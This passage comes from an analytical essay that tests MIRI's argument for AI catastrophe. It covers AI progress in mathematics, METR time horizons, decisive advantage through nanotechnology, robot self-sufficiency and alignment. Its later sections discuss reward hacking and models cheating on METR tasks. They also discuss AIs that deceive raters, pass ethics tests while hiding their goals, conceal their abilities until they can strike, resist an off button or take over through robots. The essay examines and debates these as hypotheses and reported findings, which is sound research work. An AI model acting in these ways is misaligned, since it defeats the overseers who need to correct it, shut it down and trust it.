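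Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a very important milestone. He added that it builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and that ten Balabans might have finished the work by the 1990s. This fits Bensinger's point about hardware well, since a researcher that is software can easily be copied ten times. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, relays a report that the Navier-Stokes solution took more than 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. If every agent ran throughout, that is about a century of continuous work for a single agent.

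For the other half of the Yang-Mills problem, the mass gap, Witten sees no earlier work of that kind to build on, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". He admits he may be wrong. But his distinction between completing a programme that somebody else began and inventing one matters for judging how far AI has got. Most of the public evidence so far is about whether proofs are correct, not how often the model had to invent a new approach.

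In about 16 months, AI went from failing nearly all of Tier 4 to finding proofs that settled questions specialists had been unable to answer for decades. That is close to the pace of the Go programs. It supports Bensinger's forecast in proof-finding, the field where he had most reason to expect it to hold.

### Longer tasks and open-ended research

Unlike mathematical problems, much scientific work has no precise criterion for a solution, and it involves long stretches of routine labour.

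METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how much of that labour a model can manage alone. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a later correction to its method lowered recent values by up to 20%. In spring 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements beyond that unreliable because its tasks aren't long enough.

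The time horizon grew about 270-fold in roughly three years, from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours. This looks more like steady, very fast growth than a sudden leap past the human range. A 16-hour horizon also doesn't make a model as good as a person who works for 16 hours, since the model still fails half the tasks of that length.

Cheating makes the newest figures harder to interpret. A model cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing it, for instance by exploiting the scoring program. METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is shorter if such runs count as failures than if they count as successes, and METR did not regard its figures as robust. Cheating may reveal something about a model's goals, but it also means that a high score can overstate ability.

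Kirgis and colleagues ran a more open-ended test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers, so the agents were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the two papers judged the results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

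Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and people who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. Still, this is better evidence about research than most benchmark scores, because the judges knew the subject and had no answer key. It suggests that an agent can write the code and run the experiments without producing a contribution that experts accept.

AI may already be doing some of the more open-ended work in mathematics, though. Several mathematicians suspected that the model itself had posed some of the questions in the October release. These questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can find questions worth answering, at least in a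 field where it can quickly test whether an answer works.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a similar dispute over Navier-Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Until someone establishes who contributed what, neither result clearly shows that AI can outdo experts without using their work.

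### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research is itself a kind of science, which is another reason to expect a jump. In *The Problem*, MIRI describes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems are better at improving it further. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how fast the research gets harder. For example, one generation of AI might take 12 months to develop, and each generation might double the speed of research. If every generation is equally hard to develop, the next ones take six months, three months and so on, and an unlimited number would fit into two years. If each generation is twice as hard to develop as the one before, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed and every generation takes 12 months. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The first pattern must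 also reach a limit at some point, because manufacturing chips and training models take time.

Anthropic has looked for an acceleration in its own research and found no sustained doubling of its pace. This is evidence that a runaway loop had not already begun there, but weaker evidence about what will happen when AI can do more of the job. If writing code takes up half of a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project only goes twice as fast, because people still do the rest at the old speed. AI would have to eliminate 90% of the time to make research ten times faster. A company could therefore automate most of its research and see only modest gains until late in the process.

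The leap in mathematics also happened without any demonstrated feedback loop. Bensinger's forecast doesn't strictly need one, but a loop would make it much easier to believe that AI will far exceed human scientists in every science.

### What sceptics say

One sceptical argument is that progress will run into diminishing returns. Epoch's extra attempts on the Erdős problems are a small example, because spending more on the same model didn't solve proportionally more problems. The original run cost about $20,000 and solved two problems. Epoch spent roughly ten times as much to reach five, and another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed.

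Returns can diminish for each model while the best available model keeps improving, as has happened so far, because developers keep releasing new models. Within two months of Epoch's announcement, OpenAI's next model had solved many of the problems that had defeated Astra. This pattern isn't guaranteed to continue, and a sceptic can fairly ask what each new model costs to develop.

Sceptics also say that benchmarks don't measure discovery. This objection was strong when the evidence consisted of problems with known answers, but it is weaker now that AI has settled open ones. Those who made it now mostly argue instead that proofs are only part of a mathematician's work. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who followed First Proof, an early test of AI on research problems, says that the job is to try to understand things. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to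 foretell their own future*, he says that the models in that test together solved perhaps eight problems and produced thousands of pages of garbage. Their mistakes also tended to be where a reader would easily miss them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University similarly called some of the October manuscripts AI slop.

It isn't obvious that human understanding matters to the short argument. An AI could design a better battery even if no chemist could follow its reasoning. If anything, it would be more worrying if nobody understood the most advanced science, which doesn't help Bensinger's critics. Incorrect output is a more serious problem for his forecast. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can reject bad proofs, so a system that is usually wrong can still be very productive. Most sciences can filter out errors only through experiments, which are slow. OpenAI's sign error in one manuscript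 also ruined two others that depended on it, and a long chain of unchecked reasoning about the physical world could go wrong in the same way.

Another objection is that the best AI for each science may be a separate system that is very bad at the others, just as chess engines beat general-purpose chatbots at chess. The October release is evidence against this within mathematics, where one model produced results in fields from algebra to theoretical computer science. Nobody has shown comparable breadth across the laboratory sciences. If many specialized systems did become far better than human scientists, the capability claim would be true of them collectively, but it would be less clear that any one system had an advantage over everybody else.

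### Whether AI has reached the 2023 threshold

Whether AI in late 2026 counts as STEM-level AGI depends on which of Bensinger's tests is used. One test requires an AI to match smart humans across all the work of one hard science. Mathematics is the best candidate because it needs no laboratory. OpenAI's unreleased model is far better than most mathematicians at finding proofs, but mathematicians also explain their results, build theories that others can use, and notice when their own argument makes no sense. On the public evidence, the model doesn't yet do all of this as well as a capable professional, so it probably fails the test, though not by much.

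If most of the October results hold up, the model easily passes Bensinger's looser comparison with a single working scientist, at least in mathematics. It doesn't pass in full, because he wanted the definition to include laboratory work, and the model's mathematical results don't measure that.

The original definition, based on mental machinery, is the hardest to apply because nobody can find that machinery by inspecting a model. Someone judging by an overall impression of the output, as Bensinger did with GPT-4, would have much more reason today to think the machinery is present. But the best evidence comes from subjects where proof is possible, and a model could be very good at proofs while lacking whatever a geologist uses to make sense of an unfamiliar rock face.

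Bensinger also described the threshold as the ability to eventually build a superintelligence. The rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that mid-2026 agents lacked some of the judgment needed for this, but don't show that the agents would still lack it after a thousand attempts with good feedback.

AI has arguably met a weakened version of the threshold in one subject, but it has not clearly met any full version. The prediction that AI will quickly surpass human scientists once it reaches STEM level is therefore still mostly untested. In mathematics, where there has been something like a test, AI surpassed people quickly.

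Uneven ability complicates that prediction because there may be no single moment when AI becomes as good as a human scientist. MIRI's *The Problem* forecasts that weaker systems will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. While that lasts, people have some of the time that Bensinger doubted they would have, because a system that is superb at mathematics but poor at judging open-ended research still needs human colleagues, who can see what it is doing.

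The same unevenness could make the eventual jump bigger. Suppose research consists of ten steps that each take a person equally long, and AI does nine of them 100 times faster but leaves the tenth to a human. The whole project then runs only about nine times faster than with humans alone. Once AI can do the tenth step as fast as the others, the project runs 100 times faster than with humans alone. The overall pace of research would show a useful but manageable improvement for years, then increase elevenfold when AI became able to do the last step.

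## Checking whether better science gives a decisive advantage

The second claim of the short argument is that being the best scientist in the world would allow an AI to overpower everyone else, though it does not normally give a person that power. Bensinger's two sentences give no reason for this, and in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* he admits that MIRI has never written a canonical case for expecting such AI to be so powerful. He also says the claim could fail even if AI becomes very good at science, because there may be no way to turn intelligence into control of the world, or because early systems may not be clever enough to use the ways that exist.

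### Why science might be enough

The inference has three steps: an AI that does science much faster than people will invent technologies that nobody else has, it will find a way to build them, and once it has them, it will win any conflict.

MIRI supports the last link by arguing that a 21st-century army would crush an 11th-century one because of the technology invented in between. That is surely right, but the modern army brings its factories, fuel and trained crews. A modern engineer who arrived in 1066 with only her knowledge would have none of these, and the local lord could imprison her before she built a tank. An AI in a data centre starts out more like the engineer than the army, so the middle link needs its own support.

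Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Bensinger quotes in the follow-up, tries to supply it. He thinks the main bottleneck is high-quality thought, not equipment. Anyone with an internet connection can get money anonymously and hire people for physical jobs without meeting them. Some of the equipment also already exists in nature. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble proteins, and Soares thinks they are versatile enough to be extremely useful to a mind that understood proteins well. If he is right, an AI would be like the engineer in 1066 if she could order parts by post from workshops that didn't know their purpose.

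Trees and viruses prove that very precise molecular machinery is possible. They are weaker evidence that anyone could design new kinds quickly, because evolution needed billions of years of trial and error. One commenter on the follow-up made this objection, and another replied that humans had spread into most of the planet's environments within millennia, without evolving special bodies for them. This example shows that thinking can be far faster than evolution, but people still learned to live in the Arctic through many generations of trial and error.

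Soares also expects ability to come in jumps. Someone who completes 90% of the reasoning behind a molecular machine doesn't get a machine that is 90% as useful. He adds that he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. If ability does come in jumps, a modest improvement in an AI's thinking could take it from harmless to dangerous with little warning.

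Another commenter thought that extra thinking has sharply diminishing returns, with progress growing roughly as the logarithm of the amount of thinking. If each tenfold increase gained a project one year, a 10,000-fold increase would gain only four. This is compatible with Soares's claim, because he is describing better thinking and the commenter is describing more of it. Adding more six-year-olds to a project may bring steeply diminishing returns, but that wouldn't show that better thinkers would add little.

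MIRI also quotes Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook. Russell compares the world to a larger chessboard, on which machines will at some point make better moves than people. The analogy explains how someone could predict that humanity would lose without predicting how. However, chess players start with the same pieces, and even the best program cannot beat a beginner if it has only a king. Much of the disagreement about decisive advantage is about what resources an AI would start with and how quickly it could get more.

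### The nanotechnology estimate

MIRI's usual example of a technology that would give a decisive advantage is nanotechnology, here meaning engineered molecular machinery about as capable as the machinery in living things. While discussing the follow-up with readers, Bensinger quoted figures from an unpublished draft he and a MIRI researcher prepared in 2017.

The draft describes a hypothetical group of fifty copies of John von Neumann, divided into five teams with plenty of laboratory technicians. It estimates a 50% chance that, within 25 years and without any advance in AI, they would develop nanotechnology good enough to have given a single group a decisive advantage in 2017. For a more realistic project, with $10 billion and a backer who can attract top researchers, it estimates a 15% chance of success within 10 years and 40% within 25. With $20 billion and 50 years, the estimate rises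 to 85%.

Fifty people working for 25 years is 1,250 von Neumann-years. Bensinger and his co-author would have been very surprised if a group of ten needed more than 500 years to do the job. That is 5,000 von Neumann-years, four times as much.

Bensinger calls these "ass numbers", meaning they are little more than guesses. The draft describes them as rough and intuitive, with no formal model behind them, and mentions experts who consider nanotechnology much harder. The figures therefore record what two people believed in 2017 and should not persuade anyone who doubts that the technology is feasible.

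Bensinger thinks very clever people could probably develop nanotechnology given enough time, but that AI would do it sooner. The speed matters because, according to the draft, nanotechnology probably wouldn't give anyone a decisive advantage if human engineers developed it gradually over several decades. Leaks, regulation and competition would then make it hard for any one group to get far ahead.

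### How much faster thinking speeds up research

MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times normal human speed. In one week, each would do 10,000 weeks of thinking, or about 192 years. MIRI rounds this to 200 years and describes it as scientific progress, but the calculation covers only thinking.

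MIRI acknowledges that testing would slow such a nation down, just as the steps left to people limit the gains from automating AI research. Computer engineers calculate this kind of limit with a formula called Amdahl's law. If *p* is the share of a project's time that AI can speed up, and *s* is how many times faster it makes that share, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

For example, suppose that thinking takes up 95% of a project's time and AI does the thinking 10,000 times faster. The thinking then takes 0.0095% of the project's original time, while the remaining work still takes 5%. The total is 5.0095%, so the project is finished about 20 times faster.

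The table applies the formula to a 25-year project, the length used in the MIRI draft. The last column converts an AI's assumed six-month lead over its nearest rival into the number of years researchers would need to do the same work at the ordinary pace.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Overall speed-up | Time for a 25-year project | What a six-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.3 times | 7.5 years | 20 months |
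| 95% | 20 times | 15 months | 10 years |
| 99% | 99 times | 3 months | 50 years |
| 100% | 10,000 times | 22 hours | 5,000 years |

When 30% of the work is slow, the exact speed of thought hardly matters. An AI that thought only 100 times faster than people would also finish the project about 3.3 times faster. The slow share matters much more, and nobody knows what it would be for nanotechnology. That share is close to zero for proving theorems and very large for finding out whether a drug helps patients live longer.

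The share also determines whether a lead is decisive. A 50-year lead in technology might let someone dominate a major power, but a 20-month lead would not. Even against an enemy 50 years ahead, a country with 1970s nuclear weapons could still deter an attack unless the enemy had found a way to disable them.

MIRI replies that good thinkers need fewer tests. People who design space probes can't try several designs in a day, as software developers at Google can, so they plan carefully and run cheap simulations first. To a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, every test would be slow, and it would have time to plan everything as carefully as people plan a space probe. MIRI also expects such a mind to prefer very small machinery, which can run experiments and build things much faster than human-sized equipment.

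This is a good reply because Amdahl's law treats the slow part of the work as fixed. Suppose testing takes 30% of a project, and better planning eliminates nine-tenths of the testing. The overall speed-up rises from 3.3 times to about 33 times, and the 25-year project takes nine months.

But simulations work well for space probes because engineers know the laws of motion thoroughly and have flown many probes. Nobody has an equally good model of a living cell, and building one would itself take experiments. The first tiny machines would also have to be made with ordinary laboratory equipment, at the speed that equipment allows. The 2017 draft lists this as a bottleneck, since engineers would need basic tools before they could make better ones. MIRI's reply is therefore much more convincing for an AI that already has small, fast tools than for one that still has to make them.

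A speed-up of between three and a hundred times seems easier to defend than one near 10,000. A hundredfold speed-up could still produce a decisive lead within a year or so, while a threefold one would give governments and rival developers years to respond.

### What a laboratory trial found

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned half to use only the internet. The others could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that represent stages in producing a virus.

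Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made people worse at the work. The result also doesn't rule out a substantial benefit, because so few people in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

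Some of the other results favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though chance could explain the gap. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

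These results are weak evidence about what an autonomous AI could do. The participants decided what to ask, and they often lacked the knowledge to recognise a bad answer. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. An AI running its own project could decide what it needed to know and hire experienced technicians. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

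The trial does have some bearing on Soares's claim that thought is the bottleneck. Nearly everyone in both groups failed, even though they could all look up as much written science as they liked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handiwork is easier to learn by watching somebody do it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others would succeed, so they greatly overestimated how far information would get a beginner. The AI also caused some of the failures. In one of the hardest tasks, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials, which could waste a skilled technician's time too.

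A more informative trial would compare experienced technicians directed by a current model with technicians who planned the work themselves.

### Doing without human industry

Killing everyone would be self-defeating for an AI that still needed people to run its power stations, make its chips and mine the materials for both.

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposes a milestone for the end of AI's dependence on humans. She calls an AI population self-sufficient when it could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans, and she thinks this is plausible within five to ten years.

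In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology at Understanding AI, disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

Lee's pessimism comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose robots, boxes on wheels that travelled at four miles an hour, delivered lunch on a university campus. They worked so well that he wrote they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough. Replacing human workers would take much more sophisticated robots, with hands as sensitive as a person's and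 bodies that can work for years without expensive repairs. Once somebody has a prototype that good, Lee expects that putting 100 million or more of these robots to work will take another 10 to 20 years.

Cotra thinks the main reason humanoid robots are not very useful yet is their software, which AI progress could fix. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of them a year. If they make 10,000 in the first year and double production every year, the total passes one million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. So even a hundredfold disagreement about how many robots an AI would need changes the date by only about seven years, which can't account for the gap of 40 years or more between the two forecasts. Most of that gap must come from disagreement about whether robots will soon be good and durable enough to start the doubling.

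They also disagree about tacit knowledge, which skilled workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind their machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories working again. Cotra replies that chip-making is so profitable that companies will already have trained AI to do those jobs. If they haven't, a very capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

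Cotra mentions another route that would avoid most of these problems. A superintelligent system might direct people and robots in laboratory research until it had tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. It would then need neither humanoid robots nor the chip industry's present methods. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. This is the same dispute as the one over nanotechnology, so readers who found MIRI's estimate unconvincing should also give this route less weight.

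An AI's dependence on people would delay extinction more than it would delay loss of control. Lee agrees that AI could run a whole society using human workers who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. He thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace those workers, although he hopes people would refuse. Cotra suggests that a few thousand humans might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, because mines, forests and telephone poles all over the world occasionally need somebody on the spot. The AI would have a strong reason to keep its workers alive, but no reason to let them decide anything. If this arrangement became permanent, it would count as an existential catastrophe even though humanity had survived.

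### Rival AI systems and slow institutions

If there are many powerful AI systems, they may keep one another in check, as countries do. Bensinger doubts that there will be many STEM-level systems before one of them can destroy the world. But he argues in the follow-up that having many would barely lower the risk. Suppose one system can kill all humans and wants to. If the others don't value human survival, they have no reason to stop it, and they may even help it remove some potential competitors. If no system could kill all humans alone, he expects several to cooperate.

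This is a good answer to the hope that rival AIs would protect people out of self-interest, but a weaker answer to the claim that one AI would gain a decisive advantage. A system that seized all the world's resources would take them from the other systems too, so they would have reason to resist it even if they didn't care about humans. Bensinger also assumes that none of the rivals values human survival. If even a few did, or reliably obeyed owners who wanted to live, they could warn people and help defend them. How much this would help depends on how hard it is to give AI the goals its developers intend, and on whether defence is about as easy as attack.

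Human governments are rivals too. A government that feared another country's AI project might sabotage it, secretly or by damaging its data centres. The threat of sabotage could discourage any one country from racing ahead. But the threat works only if other governments notice in time, and a very fast AI would give them less time.

In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions slow the spread of AI. Lee makes a similar point about self-driving taxis. Waymo has working technology but still needs years to build enough cars and get permission to use them. Businesses and regulators may be equally slow to give AI control of anything important.

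*Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, a summary of an interview from February 2026, describes why people who expect slow change and people who expect fast change distrust each other. The first group thinks somebody is always wrongly predicting a revolution. The second thinks its opponents never take seriously the idea of automating everything, including the work of making more AI. Cotra expects that in the early 2030s AI will beat the best human experts at every task they can do remotely. She thinks such systems could then use human labour to build robots.

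Slow institutions limit how much AI controls at any given time. They would hinder an AI less if it were trying to seize power, because it would not wait for permits or persuade customers to switch suppliers. But it would still need physical equipment, much of which comes from industries that take years to expand.

Companies may supply the equipment for their own reasons. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, warns in a paper on robotics and AI that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. An AI that waited for people to buy robots would need to invent very little. Slow adoption would delay this kind of takeover, but it would become easier each year as more robots came into use.

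### Whether AI could kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, and two colleagues set out to show that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and asked only whether AI could use them to cause human extinction, not whether it would try. Vermeer reported the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025).

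Extinction turned out to be very hard to cause, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disaster that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team concluded that even a war that used every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. But they couldn't rule out extinction by other means, so their original hypothesis failed.

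They also identified four things an AI would need to succeed. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and carry on without human support as society collapsed. Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail without all four.

These findings are a good reply to anyone who thinks that a clever enough AI could kill everyone by accident or with one quick strike. They are less useful against the short argument, which is about an AI with technology that nobody has invented yet. We can't learn much about unknown threats by studying known ones, just as an 11th-century general could not have listed the ways to destroy his castle from the air. The requirement that the AI adopt extinction as an objective is also questionable. MIRI expects people to die as a side effect, when an AI uses up what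 they need to live or its waste heat makes the Earth too hot for them.

A reader of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the study, complained that it would have benefited from a concrete example. The request is reasonable, because if critics may never point to a physical obstacle on the grounds that a superintelligence would find a way around it, then no evidence could count against the claim. But no one could fully describe a technology beyond human science. A fair compromise is to ask which obstacles clever planning could remove and which would take time and materials regardless.

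Secrecy is probably the requirement that depends most on the AI's skill. MIRI expects a superintelligent adversary to hide its abilities until it can strike decisively. The AI could also prepare many attempts at once, and only one would have to work. If ten attempts each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 65%. But a failed attempt might reveal what the AI was doing. If it made the attempts one after another, and each failure had a 50% chance of getting it shut down for good, its overall chance of success would be only about 18%.

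### Winning by numbers instead

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could gain power through numbers rather than superior science, a route that Bales and colleagues also describe. Even with roughly human abilities, he says, they could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which could give them the advantage if they coordinated against humanity.

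This route avoids several of the objections to Bensinger's version because it needs no nanotechnology and no research at 10,000 times normal speed. But it relies heavily on the systems coordinating, and a billion systems that pursued different goals, or obeyed different owners, might be no more united than a billion people. It is also slower, because people would have to build the data centres and robots first, which would give them longer to notice the danger and refuse to hand over more.

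## Checking whether developers can aim AI at intended goals

An AI with a decisive advantage would be welcome if it used that advantage as its developers intended. The third claim of the short argument is that people are not on track to know how to bring this about. Bensinger and his MIRI colleague Yudkowsky worry that such an AI will arrive before the methods for aligning it. Bensinger doesn't claim the problem is insoluble, and Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

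Yudkowsky says he would settle for a powerful AI that carried out one enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks current techniques can't achieve even that. Anyone who replies that alignment only has to be good enough therefore agrees with him about the standard, but still has to show that developers can meet it.

### Choosing a goal, instilling it and keeping control

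Aiming an AI at an intended goal involves three tasks. Developers have to choose a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to pursue, get the system to pursue it, and keep the system corrigible, meaning that it lets them correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Someone who hires an estate agent to sell a house has similar concerns. "Get the highest price" is a bad instruction if it leads the agent to lie to buyers. The agent may also care more about a quick commission than about the seller's instructions, and the seller will want to be able to sack the agent halfway through.

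MIRI calls choosing an AI's goal "outer alignment" and instilling that goal "inner alignment", and considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem. MIRI thinks developers can't yet make an AI adopt a chosen goal at all, so they are nowhere near the danger in genie stories, where people suffer because they get exactly what they wished for.

Success at one task can make up for failure at another. If a corrigible AI had a slightly wrong goal, its developers could correct the goal, and an AI with exactly the right goal might be safe even if it took no orders. Yudkowsky thinks neither approach would work on a first attempt, because human values are too complicated to instil that quickly and corrigibility conflicts with pursuing almost any goal.

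### What training selects

Developers first adjust a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts text well. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs that receive scores, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes three sources of scores, which are human ratings, ratings by another AI, and automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

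When the scores come from people, nobody rates every output. Raters compare a sample of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers raters will prefer. That model then does the scoring. A common version of this method looks for the weights that maximise:

average predicted rating − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance measures how much training has changed the probabilities of the model's outputs, and β sets the penalty for changing them. Both terms depend only on the model's outputs, and neither refers to a goal. Systems with very different goals could therefore get the same score, as in this example.

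| What the system pursues | While people can check and correct it | Once nobody can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving people honest help | Helps honestly | Helps honestly |
| High ratings | Helps in whatever way raters like | Deceives the raters or takes control of the ratings |
| Something unrelated, while knowing that it is in training | Helps in whatever way raters like | Pursues the unrelated goal |

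These systems earn the same reward, but training might still favour one of them, perhaps because its goal is simpler or closer to what the model learned from human writing. Much of the dispute between optimists and pessimists is about which system training would favour. Holden Karnofsky takes the pessimistic side in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* on Cold Takes, where he calls training by trial and error "slippery".

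MIRI points out that an AI can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having the values being tested. If a system that only wants approval reveals this in one test out of 100 on average, it has about a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row and almost no chance of passing 1,000. Large-scale testing is therefore good at exposing systems that pretend clumsily, but it can't expose one that never slips when somebody might notice.

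Developers also have no safe examples for teaching an AI some of the most important lessons. Bensinger notes in the MIRI essay that they can't show an AI real cases of it killing people and mark them as wrong, so they have to use imperfect substitutes. Human raters already reward flattery and style, and their ratings stop being useful once they can't understand what they are rating.

Developers could avoid these problems if they could read a goal directly from an AI's weights. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, are trying to do so. Bensinger lists several things that nobody knew how to check in an AI that was developing nanotechnology, including whether it was thinking only about a particular room and whether it represented the intended goal. MIRI warns that even a partial method could backfire, because developers who reject every version of an AI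 whose thoughts look dangerous may end up with one whose dangerous thoughts are harder to detect.

### Why supporters expect the wrong goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A brilliant chemist, for example, can make medicines or poisons. The thesis is a reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what is right and then do it, as some people hope. But it only describes what is possible, so it doesn't show that a particular training method will produce bad goals.

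MIRI's main argument that training will go wrong is a comparison with evolution. Natural selection had one simple criterion, how many copies of their genes creatures passed on, but it produced humans, who enjoy sugar and fat and use contraception. A taste for sweet and fatty food was a good guide to nutrition until people could manufacture junk food. Yudkowsky emphasises that human behaviour served the criterion fairly well for most of prehistory, and then technology broke many of the connections between what people wanted and passing on their genes in one quick burst. An AI could similarly behave as intended until it became powerful.

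This leads to a broader worry about situations unlike those in training. Bensinger says that almost everything people would want from a scientific AI involves such situations, since new science is by definition unfamiliar. Yudkowsky adds that an AI's abilities should carry over to new situations better than its goals do. A system with a false belief about chemistry can learn from its failed predictions, but a goal makes no predictions, so no observation can show that it is wrong. Raters can still penalise a bad goal that causes visibly bad behaviour, so Yudkowsky's argument applies best to goals that make no visible difference until the AI has much more power.

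Engineers usually deal with such surprises by letting things fail and then improving them. MIRI thinks developers will have to align the first dangerously capable AI on the first try, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Tests on weaker systems can't show whether that AI is aligned, since a system that can't take over is in a fundamentally different situation from one that can. MIRI compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power.

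Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts there will be a clean break between systems that are safe to study and systems that could kill everyone. His article reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book setting out MIRI's case. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that worked on one generation will probably work on the next. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth.

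The dispute depends heavily on how large the steps in AI ability are. In mathematics, some have been large, as OpenAI's rapid progress on the Erdős problems showed. Dangerous abilities may not jump in the same way, but developers can't safely assume they won't.

### Why shutdown is hard to specify

MIRI researchers tried and failed to write down a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down. A toy example shows the difficulty. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if somebody presses its off button first. It gains by stopping people from pressing the button. If its designers give it 12 points for being off, it gains by getting somebody to press the button straight away. If they set both scores to 10, it gains nothing either way, so it has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into any new system it designs.

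Designers could add a rule for each of these problems, but Yudkowsky expects such rules to fail in unfamiliar situations. He compares adding them to training a system on arithmetic until it understands addition, then trying to teach it that 222 + 222 = 555 as an exception. The more general its understanding, the more the exception conflicts with everything else it knows.

A small group of able people failed to find a neat solution, but one may still exist. Their work also concerned idealised agents that always choose the highest-scoring option. People routinely shut down and retrain today's language models without such a solution. This may be safe because the models have learned to cooperate, or only because they can't prevent it. If they simply can't prevent it, today's experience gives little reason to expect that a more powerful system could be shut down or retrained safely.

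### The case for optimism

Matthew Barnett, who used to research AI progress at Epoch AI, thinks the best evidence about alignment is how existing language models behave. After testing GPT-4's moral reasoning for dozens of hours, he thought it was already more law-abiding, thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of humans. It also reasoned well about strange thought experiments that were almost certainly not in its training data, which suggests it had learned more than a list of approved answers. He accepts that GPT-4 might only have been imitating morality, but he thinks it is simpler to suppose that good behaviour generalises, like other things models learn.

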